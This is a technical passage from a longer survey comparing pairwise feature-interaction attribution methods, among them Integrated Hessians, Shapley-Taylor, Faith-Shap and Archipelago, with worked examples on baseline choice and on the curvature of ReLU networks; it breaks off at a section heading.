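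For a product of n features with equal exponents, Integrated Hessians assigns 1/n of the value to the self terms in total, which is half for two features and a tenth for ten. With unequal exponents, the self terms' share can be much larger. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ to argue for gradient methods. The Shapley value credits the two features equally, which they call "unsophisticated", while IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101. For the same function, Integrated Hessians gives 98% of the value to the self term of x₁ and about 2% to the pair, even though resetting x₂ to zero removes the whole output. A low pair score can therefore mean either that two features barely interact, or that the whole output depends on their interaction but rises much more steeply with one of them.

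Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a requirement that rules this out, called the baseline test for interactions. A method that scores sets of up to k features must assign any pure joint effect of k or fewer features entirely to the set that produces it. They reason that a feature at its baseline counts as absent, so if x₁ has no effect while x₂ is absent, x₁ should get no score of its own. Integrated Hessians fails this test on the function x₁x₂.

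The failure is connected to a property that many users want, which is that each row of the matrix adds up to its feature's IG attribution. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), IG attributes 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. A matrix that passes the baseline test has zeros on its diagonal here. If it is also symmetric, its two rows have the same sum, so they cannot add up to 2/3 and 1/3. Therefore, no method can pass the baseline test and always produce a symmetric matrix whose rows add up to the IG attributions. Integrated Hessians always produces such a matrix, so it fails the test.

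### Two repairs

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's repaired version, augmented Integrated Hessians, first removes the pure effects of single features and pairs from the model and assigns each effect to its own feature or pair. It then applies Integrated Hessians to the remaining joint effects of three or more features. For x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the original method gives the pair of x₁ and x₂ a score of 1/2 + 2/9 = 13/18, and the augmented one gives it 1 + 2/9 = 11/9. A third of the three-way product still goes to the self terms, which the baseline test permits because the product involves more than two features. However, the rows of the augmented method do not, in general, add up to IG attributions, as they do in the original.

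Their second gradient method, Sum of Powers, keeps joint effects of every size off the diagonal. In a product of s features, where s is at least 2, each pair gets the share

(m_i + m_j) / ((s − 1)|m|).

For x₁²x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the two pairs that contain x₁ get 3/8 each and the remaining pair gets 1/4. Integrated Hessians gives the same pairs 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, and assigns the remaining 3/8 to the diagonal terms.

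For a general model, a pair's score is the sum of two parts. The first is the Shapley value of feature j in the IG attribution to feature i, treated as a function of the input with feature i fixed at its input value. Exchanging i and j gives the second. For x₁²x₂ the parts are 2/3 and 1/3. Recording the parts separately instead of adding them, with J_i as the self term, makes the rows add up to IG attributions again. This holds for any model that IG can handle, because the Shapley values in row i add up to feature i's attribution at the full input minus J_i, its attribution when it is the only feature present. The resulting matrix also passes the baseline test, but it is not symmetric.

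Products of powers, such as x₁²x₂, receive so much attention because they determine how a method treats many other functions. Suppose a method is linear and its scores for the successive Taylor polynomials of f around the baseline converge to its scores for f. Each polynomial is a weighted sum of products of powers, so the scores for those products determine the scores for the polynomial and, in the limit, for f. Two methods that meet both conditions and divide every product in the same way therefore give the same scores, so choosing between such methods means choosing how to divide these products.

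Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state this theorem for all analytic functions, assuming that each equals its Taylor series over the whole region of interest. This assumption fails for many networks. For example, the Taylor series of the sigmoid around 0 converges only for inputs between −π and π. The same argument works without this assumption under a stronger continuity condition, which requires the scores to converge for any sequence of polynomials whose values and first two derivatives converge to those of f. This is enough because polynomials can approximate any smooth function on a box in this sense.

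### The Shapley-Taylor index

The Shapley-Taylor index starts from random orders, as the Shapley value does. At order 2, meaning that it scores single features and pairs, the definition by Dhamdhere and colleagues has two parts. The score of a single feature is J_i, its effect when every other feature is at its baseline. For a pair, one draws a random order of all the features and lets T be the set of features that come before both i and j. The pair's score is the average, over all orders, of

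δ_ij(T) = f(x_{T∪{i,j}}) − f(x_{T∪{i}}) − f(x_{T∪{j}}) + f(x_T),

which measures how much the two features interact when the features in T are already present. Written out for d features, the average is

(2/d) Σ_T δ_ij(T) / C(d−1, |T|),

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain neither i nor j, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the difference δ₁₂ is 1 if x₃ is present and 0 if it is absent. Feature 3 comes before both of the others in a third of all orders, so the score for features 1 and 2 is 1/3. The other two pairs also score 1/3, and the single features score 0.

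The interaction distribution axiom distinguishes the Shapley-Taylor index from related indices. It applies to functions that equal a constant c when every feature in some set is present, and zero otherwise. No smaller subset of that set may receive credit unless it has k features, the maximum size the method scores. At order 2, single features therefore get no credit for joint effects, and the joint effects of three or more features must be credited to pairs. This axiom is stricter than the baseline test, which covers only joint effects of k or fewer features.

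Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the Shapley-Taylor index is the only one that satisfies interaction distribution together with linearity, symmetry, completeness and the dummy axiom, which assigns no interactions to a feature that only adds a constant amount. Their proof uses the fact that any function of on-off features is a weighted sum of the all-or-nothing functions just described. For one of these functions with t features, the dummy axiom assigns zero to every set that includes any other feature, and interaction distribution assigns zero to single features if t is at least 2. Completeness then requires the pairs to share the whole value, and symmetry requires the shares to be equal, so each pair gets 1/C(t, 2), which is 1 for two features, 1/3 for three and 1/45 for ten.

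None of these axioms relates pair scores to single-feature attributions, but they imply that a feature's Shapley value equals its own score plus half the score of each pair it belongs to. When t features have a joint effect, each pair of them receives 2/(t(t − 1)) of it. Each feature belongs to t − 1 of these pairs, so half the sum of its pair scores is 1/t of the effect, which is its Shapley share. The index thus divides Shapley values in much the same way as Integrated Hessians divides IG attributions.

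### The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap

The older Shapley interaction index, from game theory, treats the pair as one player, places it in a random order with the other features, and averages δ_ij(T) over the sets T that come before it. Equivalently, it is the Shapley value of feature i when j is always present minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. The scores do not add up to the output change. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + cx₁x₂x₃, each pair gets c/2, so the three pairs get a total of 3c/2 from a term that contributes only c. Dhamdhere and colleagues recover main effects by subtracting half of each feature's pair scores from its Shapley value. This gives 1 − c/6 for each feature (the paper prints 1 − c/3, which would make the total wrong), so the main effects are negative when c > 6, even though each feature contributes 1 on its own.

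In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) fit scores for single features and pairs to the model by weighted least squares. For every set S of present features, the scores of all singles and pairs within S should add up approximately to f(x_S). The weights depend on the size of S, and the fit must be exact when no features or all features are present. One choice of weights gives scores that satisfy linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and completeness, and they prove that no other index of this regression type satisfies all four.

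The Faith-Shap paper objects that Shapley-Taylor scores a single feature only by its effect when all others are absent. In its example, up to eleven people work on a task. One person alone produces nothing, and a group of s ≥ 2 people produces s − p × s(s − 1)/2, where p reflects how often two people fail to cooperate. If p = 0.2, all eleven together produce 0, and the Shapley-Taylor scores are all zero, although a group of five produces 3. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the formula's 1 per person and −0.2 per pair. If p = 0.1, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a positive score of 0.1, although the formula subtracts 0.1 per pair, while Faith-Shap gives −0.09.

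These numbers make Faith-Shap the better summary of what groups of different sizes produce. But they may not make Shapley-Taylor wrong, since a person who works alone does produce nothing. Faith-Shap has the opposite weakness. For x₁x₂x₃, it gives each pair 1/2 and each single feature −1/6. The negative scores improve the fit, even though no feature ever lowers the output.

### The same derivative with different weights

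We can compare all four methods directly on multilinear functions, in which no feature has an exponent above 1. With a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, every feature has the same value t at a given point on the diagonal, the line from baseline to input. The mixed derivative at that point equals the average of δ_ij(T) when each of the other features is present with probability t. Each method's pair score is an integral of this derivative over t, with a weight that depends on the method.

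The weights follow from giving each feature in the random order an arrival time, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t. In the Shapley interaction index, the fused pair has a single, uniform arrival time, so the weight is 1. Shapley-Taylor counts the features that arrive before both i and j, so its weight is the density of the earlier of two arrival times, 2(1 − t). Dhamdhere and colleagues derive this weight from the remainder term of a Taylor series, which gives the index its name. For Faith-Shap, the formula that Tsai and colleagues give for the highest-order scores implies a weight of 6t(1 − t). For Integrated Hessians, counting both orders of i and j doubles the weight from the single-integral form, −t ln t, to −2t ln t.

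For x₁x₂x₃, the mixed derivative on the diagonal is t, and the integrals are

∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2 for the Shapley interaction index,

∫₀¹ 2(1 − t)t dt = 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor, and

∫₀¹ −2t² ln t dt = 2/9 for Integrated Hessians.

The table also includes the two-feature product and the majority function of three features, which is 1 when at least two are present. The majority function's multilinear form is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃, and its mixed derivative is 1 − 2t.

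| Method | Weight at t | Pair score, x₁x₂ | Pair score, x₁x₂x₃ | Pair score, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1 − t) | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 6t(1 − t) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Integrated Hessians | −2t ln t | 1/2 | 2/9 | 1/18 |

The weight for Integrated Hessians totals 1/2, while the others total 1, which is why its score on x₁x₂, where the mixed derivative is constant, is halved. The weights also differ in shape. Shapley-Taylor gives most weight to interactions that occur when few other features are present, and Faith-Shap to those that occur when about half are. Integrated Hessians gives most weight to points a little over a third of the way along the line.

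In the majority function, two features reinforce each other when the third is absent and are partly redundant when it is present, so the mixed derivative changes sign halfway along the diagonal. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both use weights that are symmetric about the midpoint, so the positive and negative parts cancel exactly and every pair scores zero. Faith-Shap gives each single feature 1/3, as if the function were additive. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard majority as "all about interaction", and Shapley-Taylor puts the whole output in the pairs. Integrated Hessians puts 5/18 in each self term, even though no feature has any effect on its own, and leaves only a sixth of the output for the pairs. If a network learned this function, an analyst could reach opposite conclusions about whether its features interact, depending on the index.

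Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians nearly agree on products of many features. In a product of n features, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 2/(n(n − 1)) and Integrated Hessians gives each pair 2/n². With ten features, these values are 1/45 and 1/50, while the Shapley interaction index gives 1/9. The choice between Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians therefore matters most for joint effects of two or three features, which pairwise methods are best suited to describe.

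The comparison by weights applies only when f is multilinear. Shapley-Taylor uses the output only at mixtures, where each feature takes either its input value or its baseline value, whereas Integrated Hessians uses derivatives at points between the baseline and the input. For x₁x₂ − x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the output is zero at all four mixtures, so every Shapley-Taylor score is zero. Integrated Hessians gives a pair score of 1/18 and self terms of −7/36 and 5/36, and all three sum to zero. For a measurement such as temperature, a user may care how the model behaves at intermediate values. For a word that is either in a sentence or not, half a word's presence has no clear meaning, and scores that depend on it are hard to interpret.

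### The discrete counterpart of Integrated Hessians

The Shapley-Taylor index of order 2 and Integrated Hessians define pair scores differently, so more sampling does not make their results converge. For the function x₁x₂, there are no other features to sample, so every random order gives a Shapley-Taylor score of exactly 1, while the pair score from Integrated Hessians is exactly 1/2. Sarpong and Commey are therefore wrong to state in their 2026 taxonomy that the index approximates the Integrated Hessians integral by sampling sets of features. They also state that Theorem 1 of "Explaining Explanations" proves that Integrated Hessians is unique, but that theorem only bounds the number of interpolation points that the numerical approximation needs.

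The repeated Shapley value from the previous section, also called recursive Shapley, is a closer discrete counterpart to Integrated Hessians. Dhamdhere and colleagues mention it briefly, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn work it out in full. It divides a pure joint effect of s features by giving each pair 2/s² of the effect and each self term 1/s². For x₁x₂, this matches Integrated Hessians.

Integrated Hessians and the recursive Shapley value agree exactly on multilinear functions with a zero baseline. The recursive Shapley value has two rounds, each with its own random time, α or β. Another feature counts as present only if it has arrived by those times in both rounds, which has probability αβ. Feature j must also be present in the round that scores i, and i in the round that scores j, which adds another factor of αβ. Averaging over both times gives the double integral for Γ_ij. An analyst who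 wants a version of Integrated Hessians for a model without gradients should therefore sample the recursive Shapley value rather than Shapley-Taylor. The two methods no longer agree when features have different exponents.

### The Archipelago dispute

Every method so far scores a pair by how far its effect departs from additivity. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020), argue that this is the wrong quantity to show to users. Their example is "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", which a sentiment model rates as negative. Integrated Hessians and Shapley-Taylor give positive scores to pairs such as "bad" and "awful". A reader who takes positive to mean favourable will find this absurd and may conclude the model is broken. Tsang and colleagues accept non-additivity for detecting interactions, but not for attributing a prediction to them.

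Their framework, Archipelago, separates the two tasks. ArchDetect finds interacting pairs, and overlapping pairs merge into groups that share no features. ArchAttribute then scores each group I by

f(x_I) − f(x'),

the change in output when the group's members have their input values and everything else stays at the baseline. With invented numbers, suppose the model's score is 0 with neither word present, −3 with either "bad" or "awful" alone, and −4 with both. The interaction is −4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +2, because the second word adds less than it would alone. ArchAttribute gives −4.

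Janizek and colleagues had used the same sentence to illustrate saturation. Their model classified "a bad movie" as negative with 99.81% confidence, and using all four adjectives raised this only to 99.84%. The additional adjectives could contribute almost nothing more, so the positive interaction scores correctly offset attributions that would otherwise count the same effect several times. In reply to Tsang and colleagues, they argue that ArchAttribute is a group Shapley value, which treats each group of features as a single player, rather than an interaction score, and that either quantity may be of interest depending on the application.

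The ArchAttribute score of a group is the sum of the pure joint effects J_S over every nonempty set S within the group, including its single features. An interaction score for a pair is meant to isolate J_ij, so the two sides are measuring different things. The reply is right in the setting Tsang and colleagues designed their method for, where the groups do not interact with one another. A group then contributes the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value equals its ArchAttribute score. If some interaction between groups remains, for example because a threshold removed a weak pair, ArchAttribute gives only what a group contributes when it is added first.

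Tsang and colleagues also propose an axiom, Set Attribution, under which a model that is a sum of functions of separate groups must give each group the value of its own function. In their example, x₁x₂ + x₃, the pair should get x₁x₂. Shapley-Taylor satisfies the axiom here, but Integrated Hessians doesn't because of its self terms. Shapley-Taylor fails on x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₃, because it gives the pair only x₁x₂ while the axiom requires x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. This is a fault only if the user wants the effect of the group rather than the effect of combining its members. The objection about signs is a good argument against colouring pair scores as if they measured sentiment, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

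### Which division to use

Shapley-Taylor is well suited to features that are either present or absent. It is also well suited to finding pairs that work only in combination, since it never moves part of a pair's effect to single features. It needs no gradients, so Dhamdhere and colleagues could apply it to a random forest that predicts house prices, for which Integrated Hessians is not defined. In a sentiment model, they found that an interaction involving negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" accounted for 78% of the total change in the score. The main drawback is that pair scores also contain the effects of larger groups. Raising the order to 3 separates out the three-way effects, but produces many more scores to compute and read.

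Integrated Hessians is the better choice when the analysis already uses IG and the question is why a feature received its attribution. In a model of drug response, an analyst may want to know how much of one drug's attribution comes from the drug given with it, and the row sums guarantee that the parts add up to that attribution. The method also uses the model's behaviour between baseline and input, which matters for continuous measurements. To find a feature's effect on its own, it is better to compute J_i directly than to rely on the self term, though this takes one extra model evaluation per feature.

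Sum of Powers would suit a user with continuous features who wants joint effects kept off the diagonal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn developed it theoretically and did not test it on a trained network. They doubt that any one method is best for every purpose. Faith-Shap is useful for predicting what the model would output if several features were removed at once, because its scores are fitted to those outputs. ArchAttribute is simpler than any pairwise index for measuring the combined contribution of a phrase or an image region, and it needs only two model evaluations.

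## Choosing the baseline: one reference, many references or none

The joint effect of two features depends on the baseline, whichever rule is used to divide it. An analyst can use one baseline, average over many, or avoid the choice by taking second derivatives only at the input. Sarpong and Commey argue that every feature attribution relies on assumptions of this kind, and the same is true of attributions to pairs.

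### No baseline: derivatives at the input

The input Hessian describes how the model responds to small changes around the input, which is sometimes what the analyst wants to know. SmoothHess describes the same local behavior with a smoothed Hessian. But local behavior may explain little about why the output has its value.

For example, take f = tanh(5x₁x₂), where tanh levels off as it approaches 1. At (1, 1) the output is 0.9999, and resetting either feature to zero returns it to 0. The mixed derivative at (1, 1) is about −0.008. This is close to zero, and its sign is the opposite of the joint effect's, because near saturation each feature makes the other slightly less useful. Integrated Hessians with a zero baseline gives 0.25. It gives a quarter of the output change for any smooth function h of the product x₁x₂. Substituting s = u² in the single-integral form and integrating by parts gives

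Γ₁₂ = ¼ ∫₀¹ (−ln s) d/ds[s h'(s)] ds = ¼ [h(1) − h(0)],

so it makes no difference where along the path the output levels off.

In *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019) average the Hessian over a whole data set to find the interactions in a model rather than in one prediction. Their model combines a linear regression for main effects with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. They sample the weights many times to get a mean score and a 95% interval for each pair of features, and count a pair as interacting if the interval excludes zero.

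They compare three ways of averaging a Hessian entry over the data. Averaging its absolute value detects an interaction anywhere in the data but accumulates noise, because absolute values cannot cancel. Taking the absolute value of the average lets noise cancel, but it also cancels real interactions that are positive in some regions and negative in others. Their compromise, the Group Expected Hessian, clusters the data, takes the absolute value of the average within each cluster, and weights the results by cluster size. It equals the second method when there is one cluster and the first when each data point has its own cluster.

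To measure false alarms, Cui and colleagues shuffled the target variable 500 times in each of three data sets, so that every interaction found was false. The rates should be near 5%:

| Method | House prices | Bicycle rentals | Heating and cooling of buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute average | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Group Expected Hessian | 9.7% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Average absolute value | 100% | 21% | 8.9% |

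The grouped version comes close to the intended rate of false alarms on two data sets and has about twice that rate on the third. The absolute average has the fewest false alarms, but it misses the interaction between working day and hour in the bicycle data, where rentals peak at different hours on working days because of commuting.

None of these averages helps if the model is flat at every data point, as the exclusive-or network described earlier is. Most data sets contain some unsaturated inputs, so a global average is less affected by this problem than a single Hessian. Cui and colleagues also prove that the error in their scores is at most proportional to the model's prediction error, assuming the functions have bounded slopes. Bounded slopes alone cannot be enough, because a ReLU network can approximate x₁x₂ as closely as desired while its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

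*Feature Interaction Interpretability* (Tsang, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proposes GradientNID for explaining recommendation systems. The method takes its derivatives from a substitute model. It switches off random features of one input, records the original model's outputs, and trains a smooth network g to predict these outputs from the on-off pattern. It then squares the mixed derivative of g at the point where every feature is on. The method works for models without gradients, but squaring removes the derivative's sign.

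The method has no explicit baseline, but it needs a value to represent a feature that is "off", and that value acts as a baseline. The paper uses a zero vector for a word or category, the average for a numerical feature, and the average colour of an image region.

Saturation remains a problem too, because the training data contain only on-off patterns, which don't constrain g between them. Suppose the outputs follow exclusive-or. The polynomial z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂ fits them exactly and has a squared mixed derivative of 4 at (1, 1). Replacing each z with 3z² − 2z³, which equals z at 0 and 1 but is flat there, keeps the fit exact but reduces the squared derivative to 0. The training procedure determines which kind of function g resembles.

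### One baseline

Integrated Hessians in its basic form uses a single baseline. For x₁x₂ the scores at any input are

Γ₁₂ = Δ₁Δ₂/4 and Γ₁₁ = Δ₁(x'₂ + Δ₂/4),

with the indices exchanged for Γ₂₂. At the input (1, 1), four baselines give four different accounts of the same output:

| Baseline | Output change | Γ₁₂ | Γ₁₁ | Γ₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 3/4 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
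| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 7/4 |

The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the model combines the features in the same way in every row. But moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) cuts the mixed term from a quarter of the output change to a twelfth. The self terms grow because each feature now has an effect of its own when the other is at its baseline value of 1/2.

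In the last row, the mixed term is negative because x₁ is below its baseline and x₂ is above its baseline. The sign of a score therefore depends on which side of its baseline each feature is on. In the same model, a temperature reading may interact positively with humidity when the baseline is a winter day but negatively when the baseline is a heatwave.

In the third row, x₁ equals its baseline and has no interaction with anything. This matters most for binary features, where a zero baseline gives every absent feature a score of zero. Janizek and colleagues used an all-zeros baseline to explain a model of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. The model has an on-off indicator for each of 46 drugs, and exactly two are on in any sample, so only one of the 1,035 possible pairs of indicators can have a nonzero score. That suits the application, since a drug that wasn't given should get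 no credit.

The absence of a symptom is informative in a diagnosis. If a model treats a cough differently when the patient has no fever, a zero baseline hides that interaction for patients without fever. Recoding the feature as "no fever" would reveal it, because the zero baseline would then represent a patient with fever. The coding of binary data can therefore set the baseline without anyone noticing.

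A method can also use a baseline without a path. ArchDetect, the detector in the Archipelago framework, divides the four-point difference between input and baseline by the product of the two features' distances from their baselines. This gives the average mixed derivative over the rectangle between input and baseline. Tsang and colleagues compute the square of this average once with all other features at their input values and once with them at their baselines, then average the two results. For tanh(5x₁x₂) the difference is 0.9999, so saturation at the input does not hide the interaction. The baseline still affects the result in other ways. For example, the method cannot detect interactions involving a feature whose input value equals its baseline.

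### Many baselines

When no single reference is natural, Expected Hessians averages the scores over baselines drawn from a distribution D, usually the training data:

Γᴱ_ij(x) = E[Γ_ij(x; x')], with x' drawn from D.

For two different features, Janizek and colleagues write this as the average of

(x_i − x'_i)(x_j − x'_j) αβ ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x' + αβ(x − x'))

over random baselines and over α and β, each uniform between 0 and 1. The self term has the same additional first-order part as before. A single baseline is the special case in which D always returns the same point.

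Completeness holds for each baseline, so it survives averaging:

Σ_i Σ_j Γᴱ_ij(x) = E[f(x) − f(x')] = f(x) − E[f(x')]

The scores account for the difference between the output and the average output over the baselines. This average generally differs from the output at the average baseline. For example, if the function is x₁x₂ and the baseline values x'₁ and x'₂ both have mean zero and covariance c, the average output is c, while the output at the average baseline is 0.

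Averaging over many baselines also helps with features that would score zero because they match a single baseline. Janizek and colleagues trained a network to predict heart disease from the records of 298 patients, 202 of them men, and used the training patients as baselines. For a woman, about two thirds of the baselines are men and can contribute to interactions involving sex. With a single baseline patient, those interactions would have scored zero for everyone of that patient's sex. The averaged scores showed a negative interaction between being female and the number of major vessels with calcium deposits.

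The formula from Janizek and colleagues uses the same baseline in both rounds of attribution and averages over baselines at the end. They introduce it as Expected Gradients (IG averaged over baselines) applied to itself, but strictly, that would mean averaging after the first round and then drawing new baselines for the second.

The difference shows in f = x₁x₂ with zero-mean baselines whose covariance is c. The published formula gives

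Γᴱ₁₂ = E[(x₁ − x'₁)(x₂ − x'₂)]/4 = (x₁x₂ + c)/4.

For the self-applied version, the first round gives

φ₁(x) = E[(x₁ − x'₁)(x₂ + x'₂)]/2 = (x₁x₂ − c)/2,

and the second round, with new baselines, divides this equally between the features, so each gets (x₁x₂ − c)/4. If c = 1/2, the mixed terms at (1, 1) are 3/8 and 1/8. At (0, 0) they have opposite signs.

The two versions agree on this function when the features are uncorrelated, but for x₁²x₂ they can differ even when the features are independent. In both versions, each row adds up to the feature's Expected Gradients attribution, so checking the sums will not distinguish them. The published formula seems the better default, since it is an average of ordinary Integrated Hessians matrices and needs only one baseline per sample. But its scores depend on correlations in the baseline data. These correlations cannot create an interaction in an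 additive model, whose mixed derivatives are zero, but they can change the size or sign of an existing interaction.

### An experiment with four baselines

In an appendix to "Explaining Explanations", Janizek and colleagues test how much the baseline affects the detection of known interactions. Their data have ten independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0, and the target is a weighted sum of 20 pairwise products. They train a network to predict the target and use Integrated Hessians to rank the pairs in each sample. They then multiply the top-ranked products in the target by random noise, retrain the network, and measure the error. A better ranking puts the largest products nearer the top, so the error rises faster.

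One experiment compared four baselines: a single point made of each feature's minimum, a single point drawn uniformly from the features' ranges, an average over many such uniform points, and an average over many training points. The average over training points performed best, followed by the average over uniform points, and both single baselines did worse.

The formula for a product explains most of this. If a pair has weight a, its expected score under independent baselines is

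a(x_i − m_i)(x_j − m_j)/4,

where m_i and m_j are the baseline means. The noise added to the target depends on a x_i x_j, so the ranking is ideal when both means are zero. Training points have means near zero. Uniform points have means at the middle of each range, which is usually close to zero but less reliably so. The minimum is far from zero, and it makes every Δ positive, so the score loses track of the signs of the inputs.

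A single baseline at the feature means should therefore have done about as well as the training sample, but it was not one of the four tested. The experiment is good evidence against using an extreme baseline, but weaker evidence that many baselines are better than one. Janizek and colleagues do not expect sampling to help when there is a single natural baseline.

### Tabular data, text and images

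For tabular data, a meaningful zero, such as no dose or no purchase, is a good single baseline. Otherwise a sample of training rows is safer, provided those rows are a suitable comparison for the question. Janizek and colleagues, for example, explained a classifier that separates pulsars, a type of star, from radio interference. About nine in ten of its training examples were interference, so the scores mainly described how a signal differed from interference. To learn why one pulsar looks different from others, one would draw baselines only from pulsars.

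Each sampled row is a realistic input, but the points between it and x may not be. One remedy is to choose references that resemble the input in its remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that these conditional references define feature absence differently from unconditional ones, and that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent. Conditional references suit methods that remove features in groups, but in Integrated Hessians they would reintroduce the problem that every feature matching its reference gets zero interaction.

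Text has no obvious value for a missing word. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested several baselines on networks that had learned artificial languages perfectly, so that the important pairs were known. In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical. In the other, round and square brackets must nest correctly. They also tested a language model that judges whether English sentences are acceptable, where they checked whether each word interacted strongly with its grammatical parent. A score of 1 means that the expected pairs always ranked highest, and about 0.5 is chance:

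| Baseline | Identical symbols | Brackets | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (input Hessian) | 0.93 | 0.41 | – |
| Zero vector | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Padding token | – | – | 0.52 |
| Other bracket type | – | 0.84 | – |
| Sampled valid strings | 1.00 | 0.72 | – |
| Sampled corrupted strings | 0.31 | 0.67 | – |

All rows except the first use Integrated Hessians, and dashes mark combinations without a reported result. No baseline was best in every case. The input Hessian beat the zero vector in one language but fell below chance in the other.

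Valid strings probably work better as baselines in the first language because they produce larger four-point differences. Suppose the model returns 1 for valid strings and 0 for others, there are three equally common symbols, and the input begins with "aa". With a baseline that begins with "bb", the four-point difference for the first two symbols is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. With "bc" it is 1, and with "ab" it is 0 because the first symbol has not changed. The average over all possible beginnings is 4/3 for valid baselines and 1/3 for corrupted ones. The bracket result is consistent with this explanation, because replacing every bracket with the other type keeps the string valid and changes every symbol.

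English has no such substitution. Jumelet and Zuidema found that the zero vector worked somewhat better than the padding token for Integrated Hessians, but both scores are close to chance, and the model may rely on relations other than the one they tested. Janizek and colleagues used the padding token's embedding for their sentiment examples. It seems sensible to compute the scores with both baselines and rely only on pairs whose sign and approximate rank are the same with both.

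For images, if the baseline is a single colour, pixels of that colour get no interactions, as noted earlier for black. A blurred copy of the image, one of the structured references that Sarpong and Commey list, keeps the overall colours but removes detail, so the scores reflect edges and texture. Large uniform areas get little weight because blurring barely changes them. Using training images as baselines and averaging the results avoids favouring one colour, but the intermediate points are then blends of unrelated pictures.

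Combining IG with an input Hessian does not remove the need to choose a baseline either. H-Sets, the 2026 image method described earlier, uses an input Hessian to find interacting pixels, but it starts each search from the pixel with the highest IG attribution in a region, which requires a baseline. When Mehrotra and colleagues started from random pixels instead, their measure of how well the highlighted pixels matched the model's behaviour fell from 0.65 to 0.50 for one network on bird photographs. For a different network on general photographs, the measure stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the Hessian threshold changed from 0.1 to 0.8. In these tests, the baseline-dependent starting point mattered more than the Hessian threshold.

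## Making a ReLU network twice differentiable

Integrated Hessians needs second derivatives along the path from a baseline to the input. In a ReLU network these are zero almost everywhere, so an analyst has to smooth the network or get its curvature in some other way.

### Where the curvature is

A ReLU unit is on when the number fed into it, called its pre-activation, is positive, and it then passes that number through unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so its output is a linear function of the input. The input space therefore splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, and the network is linear inside each one.

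Automatic differentiation software computes a network's derivatives by applying the chain rule to each operation. The second derivative of ReLU is 0 on both sides of the kink and does not exist at the kink, where the software returns 0 by convention. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) stresses that this convention only determines what the software computes and does not define a mathematical second derivative.

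The same paper notes that networks that also multiply activations together or normalize them can have a nonzero Hessian even if all their activation functions are ReLU. A transformer with ReLU units is an example, because its attention layers contain products. Its Hessian still leaves out the curvature at the ReLU kinks, and this omission is harder to notice than a Hessian of all zeros.

The slope of ReLU rises from 0 to 1 at the kink. Any smooth version makes the same rise over a short interval, so its second derivative is a bump with area 1. As the interval shrinks, the bump gets taller, and in the limit all the curvature is at the kink. A Hessian evaluated anywhere else does not include it. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) describes the same omission for a network's loss, where units that switch state during a step add curvature that the ordinary Hessian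 does not contain.

### A path that crosses a kink

For the earlier example f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), applying IG twice gave a mixed term of (ln 2)/4, but the formula with second derivatives gave 0. The curvature at the kink accounts for the difference. At the point (u, u) on the path the pre-activation is 2u − 1, so the unit switches on at u = 1/2. The mixed derivative is a narrow bump there. The pre-activation changes by 2 over the whole path, so the bump's area, measured in u, is 1/2 instead of 1. In the single-integral form, the weight u(−ln u) at that point is (ln 2)/2, and therefore

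Γ₁₂ = ½ × (ln 2)/2 = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173.

Each self term contains the same 0.173 from the kink, plus a first-order part:

∫ (−ln u) du from ½ to 1 = ½ − (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.153.

Automatic differentiation returns only the first-order part:

| | Limit of smoothed networks | Automatic differentiation |
|---|---|---|
| Each mixed term | 0.173 | 0 |
| Each self term | 0.327 | 0.153 |
| Sum of all four entries | 1 | 0.307 |

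The missing 0.693 is exactly ln 2, and here the completeness check exposes the error.

The calculation works for any single unit ReLU(w·x + b) that switches state a fraction u* of the way along the path. Its kink contributes

w_i w_j Δ_i Δ_j × u*(−ln u*) / |w·Δ|

to Γ_ij. In a network with one hidden layer, adding these contributions, each multiplied by its unit's output weight, gives the exact mixed terms without any smoothing. In a deeper network, let J be the jump in the gradient of f at a crossing. The contribution is then u*(−ln u*) Δ_i Δ_j J_i J_j / (J·Δ), provided that the path crosses one boundary at a time. But a path through a large network may cross thousands of boundaries, and the analyst would have to locate each one. Smoothing is usually easier.

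### A path that misses the kink

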